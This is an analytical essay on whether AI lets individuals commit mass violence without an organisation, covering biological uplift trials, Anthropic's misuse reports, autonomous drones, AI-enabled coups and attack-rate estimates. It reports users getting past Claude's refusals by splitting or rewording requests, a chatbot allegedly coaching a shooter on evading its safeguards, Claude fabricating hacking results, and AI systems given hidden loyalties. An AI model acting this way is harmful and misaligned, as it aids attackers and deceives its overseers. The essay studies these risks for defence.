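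Righetti's threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points. In the laboratory trial, on which he also worked, the success rate on a simpler set of tasks was 1.4 points lower with mid-2025 models than without AI. If the true success rate without AI was 6.6 per cent, the upper limit of the trial's confidence interval implies a rate of about 17 per cent with AI, a gain of just over 10 points. The models probably fell well short of the threshold, but the trial alone can't quite rule out a 10-point gain.

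### What the developers say

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. They have become more worried about biological risks quite quickly. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts an academic review of December 2024, which found no immediate risk from existing models, with OpenAI's view the following April that its models were approaching its "high" threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well at tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. That result contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards.

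In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. Two months later, Anthropic kept the same level of safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6, judging that the model did not need the next level. But it could not rule out that the model would help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction, as James Zhang (2026) recounts in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Anthropic also warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

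Much of the science behind known chemical and biological weapons already exists, so an AI model can be dangerous by finding it, explaining it and correcting a user's mistakes. A novel weapon of either kind requires somebody to discover something and then test it, and Montague's objection is strongest there.

A model could therefore be a real help with known weapons but fall well short of what a novel weapon requires. Help with known weapons matters more to what one person can do without an organisation, because a novel weapon is more likely to be a project for a state or a rich group, at least while testing remains so difficult.

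Outsiders have confirmed only part of what the companies claim. Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, found large gains on computer-based tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have reproduced the figure of 2.53, and Zhang and colleagues note that such company trials have had extremely small samples, of 8 to 10 people for example. The laboratory trial is the best outside check on practical skill, and it found no clear effect. (It was not completely separate from the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to fund it, though without control over the design.)

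The companies' conclusions about real attackers are even harder to check. Anthropic says it is unsure how gains in tests translate into real-world gains, and that restrictions on security information limit its understanding of who might attack. Models also increasingly seem to detect when they are being tested, so their answers may not reflect what they can do.

A company's safeguards also work only on models it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. If that gap stays small, a determined attacker won't need closed models, and the main question is how much any good model helps.

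Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with models released in 2026. Repeating the 2025 trial with a newer model would be a start, but it would need around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in 2025. That would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, assuming novices with only the internet again succeeded about 6.6 per cent of the time.

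## Whether AI can replace the people in an organisation

The laboratory trial measured how much better novices work with an AI adviser. But an attacker who wants to avoid recruiting anyone needs AI to do the recruits' work. The AI inference assumes that AI supplies only intelligence, so it may not hold if AI agents can take over much of the planning, buying, writing, supervising and physical work that an organisation's members do.

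Computer crime is the best place to look first for evidence, because nearly all of the work happens on a computer, where an AI agent could in principle do any part of it. The company that runs the agent can also often see what it did. Hackers have killed very few people, so their cases are evidence about how many staff AI can replace rather than about death tolls.

### Hacking without a team

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's AI tool for writing and running programs, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The tool helped him break into networks, chose which data to take, worked out how much to ask for and wrote the demands. The report also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to make ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, and sold it to others.

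A few months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a larger operation by a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded against "a handful". Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

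If people did 10 to 20 per cent of the work, each of them achieved as much as five to ten people would have without AI. This is only a rough guide to how far a team could shrink, because Anthropic based its estimate on the number and pattern of requests, and it isn't clear how many automated requests equal one person's decision about whom to attack. The group also had to build the system that directed the agents, and it seems to have handed its access to other teams afterwards. So the campaign needed fewer hackers but still had an organisation behind it.

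Claude also made things up. It claimed to have found passwords that turned out not to work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The Stack also quotes a security consultant who objected that Anthropic's account contained no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same hackers had attacked them. SC Media points out that the company did not explain how it had identified the Chinese state as responsible, and that no government had publicly confirmed this. SC Media puts the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 per cent, which could mean either that the targets had good defences or that the method had serious limits.

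We can't tell whether that rate is poor without knowing how often human hackers succeed against similar targets. A low success rate may not matter much to a hacker, because he loses a few minutes on a failed attempt and can move on to the next target. A failed attempt at mass murder is much more likely to end in the attacker's arrest or death.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored 832 accounts, all banned by Anthropic for malicious hacking, on how worrying their use of AI was. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the next six. The hackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score and accounted for about 8 per cent of its variation.

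An analysis of 832 hackers' accounts caught by Anthropic concludes that the most dangerous hackers now stand out for orchestration, meaning how well they link AI agents so that one step leads to the next without a person. This conclusion rests heavily on one espionage campaign, which got the maximum risk score despite using about as many techniques as many medium-risk accounts. Most of the hackers used AI in less impressive ways. Two thirds used it to write malicious programs, and only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move through a network after breaking in. The sample also includes only hackers whom Anthropic caught, so the most careful ones may be missing.

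### Is skill or organisation the bottleneck?

AI should create many new hackers if people mainly lack the skill, but if they mainly lack money, contacts and a team, it should help those who already have them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) examines this for a ransomware gang of about ten people with $1 million that attacks small and medium-sized companies. It uses estimates from nine human experts and from an AI model asked to play the part of several experts.

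The simulated experts disagreed most about whether AI can replace the people in an organisation. Some thought AI would make mass violence possible for groups that had money and organisation but lacked technical skill. Others thought the main barriers were criminal contacts, funds, teamwork and willingness to take risks, and that AI would leave these in place. An AI model wrote both sides, so the exchange is a useful list of arguments but provides little evidence about which side is right.

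The human experts had a similar disagreement. Some argued that the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate (a criminal who carries out attacks using a gang's software) is getting the gang to accept you. One gang, LockBit, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts thought newcomers could do without a gang by reusing old ransomware, but some doubted that victims would take an unknown criminal's threats seriously. They had less doubt that AI could speed up the technical work, which takes most of an affiliate's time, although a gang might not want the attention that many more attacks would bring.

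Some of these barriers would not stop a mass killer. A ransomware gang needs a reputation because it has to persuade strangers to pay, but a killer doesn't need his victims to trust him. He does have to get a weapon and use it, a problem hackers don't have.

### Staff work outside hacking

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people used Claude for jobs that would normally need staff.

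| Job | What AI did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Compiled files on religious leaders across Asia for one Chinese operator, in place of a team of analysts | Chose the targets |
| Engineering | Did most of the programming for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards in Mali | A consultant directed the work, and the intelligence service got the system |
| Procurement | Found middlemen for a Russian buyer and drafted requests that hid the real customer | Sold and shipped the goods |
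| Communication | Ran over 4,700 fake dating profiles, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Made live video calls |
| Supervision | Checked code that another copy of Claude had written for a weapons project in Yemen | Set the goals and tested the hardware |

These are among the most striking cases Anthropic found, and the company says they are not typical, but they show that AI can do more than give advice. Without AI, for example, the consultant in Mali would have needed programmers, any of whom might have objected to a system that let the intelligence service examine people's phone records without a court order. But AI didn't replace the intelligence service, which can detain the people it identifies.

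The studio behind the dating apps divided its work between AI and people. It used about three AI profiles for every real person, and paid the real people mainly to convince customers that the apps were authentic. If AI becomes good enough at live video, the studio may no longer need these people.

Besides replacing people, AI can help an attacker recruit them. In another case, a Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach possible informants in Syria in the local dialect and to translate their replies as they arrived. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that AI might similarly help armed groups build alliances that used to take decades of training, funding and personal contact. They have the least confidence in this part of their analysis of terrorism because they know of no case where AI has made such cooperation possible.

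CyberScoop (2026) summarised Anthropic's message as saying that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. That may be true of skill, but states are using AI too. For example, a group of Russian hackers set up AI agents that rebuilt its malicious programs whenever security software detected them. A lone criminal with the same AI model may still lack the salary, protection from arrest and friendly government that state hackers have.

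### Can an attacker trust AI staff?

The terrorist leaders Jacob Shapiro studied kept accounts because they couldn't trust their members with money. An AI agent won't inflate its expenses, but it may report a success it hasn't had, as Aum Shinrikyo's weapons makers did. An expert can catch many of these mistakes, but a novice often can't, and he may not be able to ask anyone else without revealing the plot.

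One answer is to have a second agent check the first, as the group in Yemen did. This works less well if both are copies of the same model, because they may make the same mistakes. Agents can also divide up a job. In Anthropic's 2026 account, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers had a lead agent split the work of exploring networks among many other agents, which ran at the same time. But agents that do more without a person watching have more chances to do something their user didn't want, which would be a serious problem for someone trying to stay hidden.

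Replacing people with AI agents also changes the risk of exposure. Any one of a hundred human members could expose the organisation, whereas the main risk with a hundred agents from one company is that the company notices. That risk could be large, because the company can record everything the agents do, which is more than the police usually learn from an informer. Anthropic took about ten days to work out the full extent of the espionage campaign after detecting it.

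Users have found ways around this. Many in the 2026 cases divided their work into pieces that looked innocent or reached Claude through resellers. Claude refused nine out of ten of one Iranian hacker's openly malicious requests, but he had more success after splitting them up. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties worked for a month using access stolen from Anthropic's customers. A company also can't monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own computers. The finished system in Mali used such models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant who built it but could not switch it off.

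### Work that needs hands

AI has begun to direct physical work in laboratories. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes a system based on GPT-4 that planned some well-known chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory equipment, although people had to carry the sample plates between machines. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of experiments for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. People still had to handle the chemicals that went into the machines.

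An automated laboratory could do experiments for customers who lack the practical skill, as some laboratories already do for a fee. But those customers would still depend on the staff who stock and repair the laboratory, and on a company that can refuse a suspicious order.

Robots work best in places that people have arranged for them, such as a warehouse or a production line. A lone attacker's garage is not set up that way, and a robot that could do everything a human helper does there would be a much bigger change than a better chatbot. For now, the physical part of a project can delay the rest. The weapons developers in Yemen test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. AI could shorten the desk work between tests, but the developers still had to supply the hardware and carry out each test.

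### One soldier per weapon

Killing thousands of people with rifles takes many people willing to fire them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that autonomous weapons remove this requirement. If a small drone can find and attack a person without supervision, the number of victims depends on how many drones the attacker has rather than how many people will fight for him. Russell concluded in his BBC Reith Lectures (2021) that such weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction.

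He also warned that they could be selective. A nuclear bomb kills everyone nearby, whereas a drone might attack only people who fit a description. Drones that could do this reliably would take over the killing and some of the searching that groups of civilians did in Rwanda.

Most armed drones still need human operators. In June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia to attack air bases, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said a matching number of operators had taken part. Full autonomy would have made most of those operators unnecessary, but Ukraine would still have needed the people who spent a year and a half planning the operation and getting the drones to their launch sites.

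A simple formula separates the two kinds of labour:

people needed = N/k + N/m

Here N is the number of drones, k is how many one operator can control at once, and m is how many one person can build, transport and maintain. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has 1,000 drones and m is 10. If each drone needs its own operator, the attacker needs 1,100 people. If one operator can control all 1,000, the attacker needs 101. Autonomy cuts the staff by about nine tenths, but improving it further would not reduce the 100 people needed to build, transport and maintain the drones.

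The usual reply to Russell is that weapons still need factories, supplies and maintenance. This is a good reply if a lone actor has to do all that work himself, but a weaker one if he can buy finished drones. The September 11 hijackers, similarly, did not have to build their airliners.

Paul Scharre, a military analyst and former US Army Ranger, raised further objections in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), a response to a short film that Russell had helped to make. He thought someone would probably develop defences against small drones, and he doubted that governments would mass-produce them for killing civilians, that terrorists would get military weapons in large numbers, or that they could coordinate a big attack if they did. The last objection has weakened the most, because AI could coordinate the machines for them. By 2024 a Chinese company had flown more than 10,000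 display drones from a single computer, although those followed fixed routes and nobody was trying to stop them.

The war in Ukraine has also weakened the first objection, because both sides now make small attack drones in enormous numbers. They make them mainly to fight each other's armies, but a government could also use them against civilians. Scharre's doubts about terrorists have held up better. For now, autonomous weapons look more useful to a government with factories and trained crews than to a person with neither.

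### What rulers need from people

Hannah Arendt thought this dependence on other people limited even the worst governments. In *On Violence* (1970), she distinguished between power, which comes from people acting together and lasts only as long as they do, and violence, which relies on implements. She wrote that the extreme form of power is all against one, while "the extreme form of violence is One against All". A ruler with few supporters can do great harm with the right weapons, but he still needs people to use them. She argued that no government had ever relied on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers.

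She saw robot soldiers as one possible exception, because they would remove the human factor and might let one man kill anyone he wanted by pushing a button. In 1970 this was a distant possibility, but Dario Amodei treats it as a practical danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how cruel they will be. An autocrat with capable enough AI would not face those limits.

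People sometimes refuse orders to attack. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and planned to storm the Russian parliament, which a large crowd was protecting. Officers in the elite unit assigned to lead the assault refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. If the plotters had commanded robots, they would not have needed those officers.

Refusal often fails to prevent a massacre. Some men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 avoided the shooting, but the killing went ahead without them. Suppose that a ruler has 10,000 armed men and needs 2,000 of them to carry out a massacre. He can go ahead even if 8,000 refuse, as long as they don't fight the others. If only 500 will obey, he can't. But if machines reduce the number he needs to 100, the same 500 men are more than enough, although nobody has become more willing to kill.

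AI therefore matters most to a ruler whose forces are reluctant to carry out a massacre. A ruler whose forces obey any order could already carry one out, and machines would mainly make it faster or cheaper. It is hard to know how common reluctant forces are, or how many massacres they have prevented, because a ruler who expects his soldiers to refuse may never give the order.

### Seizing an institution

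Someone who wants the resources of an organisation can also try to take one over. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize control of a government. Someone planning a coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least to do nothing. Their cooperation matters less if AI systems can do their jobs.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone with access to a system's development might give it a secret loyalty, and the armed forces or the civil service could then adopt the system without noticing. Or the leaders of an AI company or government project might keep the most capable systems to themselves, and so be far better at planning, hacking and designing weapons than anyone who could stop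 them.

Most lone actors could do none of these things, because even the smallest group in these scenarios starts with high office or privileged access to advanced AI, which few people have. But the scenarios also make the claim that mass violence needs an organisation less reassuring. A handful of plotters could end up commanding an organisation far too large for them to have built, whose human members had never agreed to follow them.

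The argument has some weak points. Armies buy equipment slowly, and they may be reluctant to give machines control of their weapons. Robots need electricity, spare parts and people who can repair them, so technicians might be able to refuse to cooperate, as soldiers once could. Rivals would have AI too, unless one group was far ahead. These obstacles would give other people time to respond, but most of the obstacles would shrink as AI systems took over more of the repair and supply work.

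Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers and governments agree on rules against using AI for coups, test AI systems for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving any one person sole control of the most capable systems. They also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Such refusals would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers provide. Soldiers decide for themselves, so an order may divide an army, but thousands of copies of one AI model are likely to respond in much the same way, so all of them might refuse, or none.

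Current models do not reliably refuse harmful requests. Claude refused when a user linked to the Chinese security services asked for a weekly report on people who might cause unrest. After he reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. A government that runs its own model can train it to obey without any rewording.

That user already had a police force to act on the list. Someone without one could have obtained the same ten names but done little with them. The people who compile lists, operate weapons and carry out orders cost a government money and might resist it, and AI could reduce both problems. A lone actor could also use AI for some of this work, but he would still have to find a weapon, reach his victims and avoid the police.

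## How many people would try

Most people who could overcome those obstacles have no wish to kill anyone. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and that people with the ability may be less likely than others to have the motive. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner may be able to attack a school but is unlikely to have spent ten years learning virology.

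Amodei worries that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the virologist's abilities. The danger would then grow even if nobody became more violent, because people who already wanted to kill would gain the means.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is a difficulty for this argument. Amodei replies that if an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled, however rare the motive is among them. Suppose one in 10,000 skilled people wants to commit a massacre, compared with one in 1,000 unskilled people. If only skilled people can do it, every successful attacker will still be skilled. This reply works well for attacks that are hard to carry out, but it doesn't explain why educated people would be common among terrorists who use knives or guns. The negative correlation between skill and motive is therefore plausible but far from proven.

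In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He thinks any large population contains some of them. More people would presumably attempt mass violence on a smaller scale, since a person can want to kill five thousand people without wanting to end civilisation.

### From 30,000 people to 100 million

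A simple formula shows why the number of able people matters:

attempts per year = able people × share of them who try each year

Kevin Esvelt roughly estimated that 30,000 people could already assemble a virus. If one in a million of them tried to cause an epidemic each year, there would be one attempt about every 33 years. If AI raised the number of able people to 100 million and the share who tried stayed the same, there would be 100 attempts a year.

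The share is a guess, though, and the answer is only as good as the guess.

| Share who try each year | With 30,000 able people | With 100 million able people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.03 | 100 |
| One in 100 million | 0.0003 | 1 |
| One in 10 billion | 0.000003 | 0.01 |

The good behaviour of trained biologists does little to narrow down the share of people who would try. If 30,000 people had been able to cause an epidemic for 25 years and none had tried, the true share could still be as high as four in a million a year. At that rate, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no attempts in 750,000 person-years. The share could also be a thousand times lower.

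Lone terrorists offer another rough comparison. Cengiz and Karademir compiled 923 of their attacks from 2010 to 2024, which is about 60 a year, or one a year for every 120 million people in the world. At that rate, 100 million able people would make slightly less than one attempt a year. The true rate of lone violence is higher, because the list leaves out school shooters without an ideology and plots that the police stopped. But few of the attackers on the list can have hoped to kill thousands, so one in a million looks like a high but not absurd guess.

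The example also assumes that the people AI makes able are as likely to try as those who were able before. If Amodei is right, they are more likely. Suppose that one in ten million trained biologists would try each year, and one in a million of the people AI makes able. Attempts would then rise from 0.003 a year to 100, about 33,000-fold, although the number of able people rose only about 3,300-fold. In his model of engineered epidemics, Righetti assumed instead that trained biologists are more likely to try. A biologist may be more likely to think of a virus as a weapon. There is hardly any evidence on which of them is right.

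Attempts may also depend on one another, because killers imitate other killers. Amodei points out that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later, without any change in technology to explain the shift. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.54 per cent chance of success, as in the earlier invented example of a novice with good AI advice. With 100 independent attempts every year, the chance of at least one success in a given year is 42 per cent. If imitation instead produces 1,000 attempts in one year out of ten and none in the others, the average number of attempts is the same, but the chance of at least one success in a given year is only about 10 per cent. The year with the attempts would have about five successes. Several quiet years would then be weak evidence that the danger is small.

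The success rate matters just as much as the attempt rate. At a success rate of 0.54 per cent, 100 attempts a year lead to about one success every two years. At 0.06 per cent, the figure for the same novice without AI, they lead to about one every 17 years. If "able" means that a person would probably succeed, then applying a low success rate as well counts the same difficulty twice. But under that definition, it would also be wrong to describe 100 million people as able. The laboratory trial with novices gives no reason to think that the AI models of mid-2025 had brought the number of able people anywhere near that figure.

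### Why there is so little terrorism

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". His answer is that most people don't want to do it and are busy with other things. Nearly every adult in a rich country can get hold of a car or a kitchen knife and could kill several strangers with it, but almost nobody does. Lack of ability therefore rarely prevents small attacks, and one might expect the same of larger attacks if they became easy.

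The rarity of attackers protects people much better against small attacks than against large ones. If one person in 100 million kills ten people each year, about 800 people die annually worldwide. If those 80 or so attackers each killed a million people instead, about 80 million would die.

Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge or something else has held people back.

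Amodei himself gives several reasons why people who could use a biological weapon might not want to. It could easily infect the attacker. It doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, who imagine themselves with a gun. It is also hard to aim, which matters to someone who hates his classmates, his employer or a particular ethnic group. The work could take months, even with an AI model explaining each step, and most disturbed people don't have the patience for that.

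The point about patience is weaker than it looks, because at least one violent teenager spent months planning. Mother Jones, citing CNN's account of court documents, reports that a Finnish boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare. But asking a chatbot questions is much easier than spending four months on experiments that keep failing.

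Kempkey and colleagues note that terrorist groups with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits, money and legitimacy, and may lose all three if they kill indiscriminately. That risk should restrain a group that governs territory or hopes to. It wouldn't have restrained Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader wanted to bring on the apocalypse, and it doesn't apply to a lone actor with no supporters to lose.

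According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, terrorist groups typically favour methods that are reliable, cheap and frightening, and they keep using familiar weapons such as guns, bombs and vehicles because these work. Even the September 11 attacks combined two methods terrorists had used before, hijacking and suicide attacks.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is the gap between what AI makes possible and what violent people do, but he considers this gap "very flimsy protection". He argues that disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, that some ideological terrorists are patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and that someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has a reason to choose biological weapons. He also warns that future advances might let attackers select their victims. He thinks an attack is unlikely to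 happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk is serious across millions of people over a few years.

Amodei adds that the motive "only has to materialize once". That is too strong unless the attacker is also likely to succeed. At a success rate of 0.54 per cent, it would take about 128 attempts for at least one success to be more likely than not. His argument therefore depends on AI making attempts much more likely to succeed, as well as enabling more people to try. He is right, however, that it is unwise to rely on a reluctance nobody can explain.

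### What attackers have done with AI

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, killed himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing, and Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) reports that they called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity. He was a trained soldier and nobody else died, so there is little sign that AI made the attack worse.

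In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. Kempkey and colleagues list the bombing among the year's attacks in which the attacker used AI for planning. The claim comes from federal investigators, who said Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Prosecutors accused another man of supplying some of the materials, but that man died in custody before trial. If the allegations are true, Bartkus had help and was not strictly a lone actor. Nobody has shown that he would have failed without the chat program, and help with getting materials may well have mattered more than any advice the program gave him.

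The Tumbler Ridge case is much deadlier and more disputed. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and five children and an adult at a secondary school in the Canadian town, then killed herself. OpenAI has confirmed that its automated system flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use* reports, citing anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal, that roughly a dozen employees debated what to do and some wanted to call the police. The company decided there was no credible or imminent threat and banned the account. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

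What ChatGPT told her is less certain. In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it said were extracts from her conversations, in which the chatbot gave her tactical advice and explained how to word her questions to get around its safeguards. CityNews noted in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) that the magazine did not disclose its sources. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. In November, Mother Jones published further extracts about guns. British Columbia's departing attorney general called them "deeply disturbing", according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026). The province, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI. Outsiders may eventually be able to check the extracts because of a ruling that Global News covered in *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

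Even if the extracts are genuine, it is hard to say whether the advice made the shooting deadlier. People with guns have killed eight or more in schools many times without a chatbot. It is easier to see how a call from OpenAI to the police in June 2025 might have changed the outcome, but that isn't certain either. Van Rootselaar had already been hospitalised involuntarily, and police had visited her home. At one point they took guns away and later returned them, though she used different guns in the shooting. OpenAI has since changed its rules and says it would now report such an account.

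### Does AI make people more willing to attack?

All three cases raise the possibility that AI affects the attempt rate by changing what people want, as well as what they can do. Mother Jones interviewed five specialists in threat assessment, the work of judging whether a troubled person is likely to become violent. Several warned that chatbots can speed up violent thinking. Andrea Ringrose, who does this work in Vancouver, described vulnerable people who look for "credibility and validation" and find a chatbot that also helps them plan. Another specialist said that getting technical information made insecure people feel powerful.

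If this is common, Amodei's picture is incomplete, because he treats the number of people with the motive as largely separate from the technology. But the evidence is thin. Most of it comes from confidential cases that outsiders can't examine, and one of the specialists cautioned that a shooter's motives usually have many causes. Specialists are also much less likely to meet people whom a chatbot talked out of violence than people whose conversations went badly.

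Some attackers would use AI even if it had no effect on violence. ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, about a tenth of the world's population, so if attackers were typical people, about one in ten would be a user. The share should be higher among young people in rich countries. A growing number of attackers should therefore have chatbot histories whether or not AI causes attacks. To show that it does, researchers would need to find that AI users attack more often than similar people who don't use it, or that attacks are becoming more common overall and nothing else explains the increase.

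### What the reviews have found

In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) looked at the public cases up to September 2025, including Las Vegas and the Finnish school stabbing. He found none in which AI had given attackers a capability that was otherwise hard to get, or had significantly changed what they could do. Most extremists who used AI were making propaganda, and even for that it had not become their main tool. In a study of far-right groups and personalities in Britain, only about 2 per cent of their posts on X featured AI-generated content.

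Wells's comparison with organised crime is more informative than the cases. Criminals quickly took up AI for fraud, fake identity documents and hacking, so the tools are evidently not too difficult or too well guarded for people with bad intentions. Wells suggests that terrorists may find their existing methods good enough. If so, better AI models won't necessarily lead them to switch. He still expects AI to turn up in more investigations as more people use it.

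Two later reviews reached similar conclusions. Kempkey and colleagues (August 2026) found limited evidence that AI had substantially improved the outcome of any attack. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) concluded in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that AI makes research and propaganda more efficient, but they found little evidence of new capabilities. They argue that terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways to communicate, from newspapers to social media, but have usually chosen weapons that are cheap, familiar and easy to adapt.

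History also supports Glazzard and colleagues' warning against trusting frightening forecasts. In 2009, President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". Nobody has yet been able to attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation with confidence, and meanwhile terrorists have killed people with knives and vehicles. Officials who prepare for an imagined catastrophe have less time and money for the attacks that do happen.

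Their account of how terrorists choose weapons is reassuring only while biological weapons remain expensive and difficult to make. If AI and commercial laboratories ever made one cheap and easy, it would become the kind of weapon that Glazzard and colleagues expect terrorists to choose.

We can't test this with the cases so far, because all the attackers used guns, knives or explosives. These cases are decent evidence that AI has not transformed ordinary attacks, but they provide almost no evidence about what would happen if an attacker with a good AI model tried something much harder.

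### The likelier use

Ryan Brobst, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in Breaking Defense that AI companies worry too much about exotic weapons and too little about guns and bombs. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with conventional weapons. Many of their attacks fail through incompetence or bad planning, and AI might help them avoid these failures. He reports that Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI among its supporters, and that a study of Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group, found that its members had used AI in planning attacks.

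To show how much knowledge can matter, Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, with five deaths by his count, to the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares two attacks from 2015, one in San Bernardino, California, that killed 14 people and the Paris attacks that killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics. But a married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, whereas Islamic State sent three teams to Paris. AI advice could help a couple plan better, but it wouldn't give them more attackers.

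Brobst is very probably right that conventional attacks are the more likely use of AI, but that doesn't make them the larger danger. Terrorism killed 5,582 people in 2025 by the Institute for Economics & Peace's count, so if AI made it 10 per cent deadlier, about 560 more people would die each year. Righetti's central estimate for engineered epidemics implied about 12,000 additional deaths a year on average. His estimate could easily be ten times too high, and then the two dangers would be roughly similar in size. A company would then have good reason to guard against both. One advantage in guarding against conventional attacks is that officials can learn from real cases.

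### Whether AI favours the defenders

Kevin Kelly replied in The Technium that society can use the same AI to stop a lone villain. Broekaret and Clarke, writing about Islamic State and AI, also reject the assumption that a new technology must transform terrorism. But they acknowledge that extremists have often had a head start. For example, extremists built recruitment networks on social media years before the platforms had staff to remove them.

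Tumbler Ridge shows both Kelly's idea and how it can go wrong. An automated system identified Van Rootselaar eight months before she killed anyone, but people then had to decide whether she was one of the few users who intended violence.

That decision is hard because real attackers are rare. If 100 of ChatGPT's 800 million users were planning a massacre, a system that flagged 99 of them and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would flag about 800,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged user in 8,000 would be a real attacker. Police could not investigate them all, and trying to would frighten many people who write crime novels or say things they don't mean. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that such monitoring produces many false alarms, and that police don't always act properly on the real ones. A better AI system could reduce the errors, but some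 people don't know themselves whether they will go through with an attack.

Having the same AI also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay to use it for defence. Anthropic runs a separate AI system that blocks answers about biological weapons, and Amodei says this adds close to 5 per cent to the cost of running some of its models. A competitor can save that money by leaving the protection out, so he thinks governments may have to require it. Such a requirement still wouldn't cover downloaded models.

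Amodei objects to relying on defence mainly because it is slower than attack in biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require large numbers of people to organise quickly. Suppose infections double every three days. If officials take 30 days to notice an outbreak and bring it under control, 100 infections become about 100,000. If AI helps them do this in 15 days, 100 become 3,200. Faster defence could therefore prevent most of the harm, but AI can shorten only some of the delay. It might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it.

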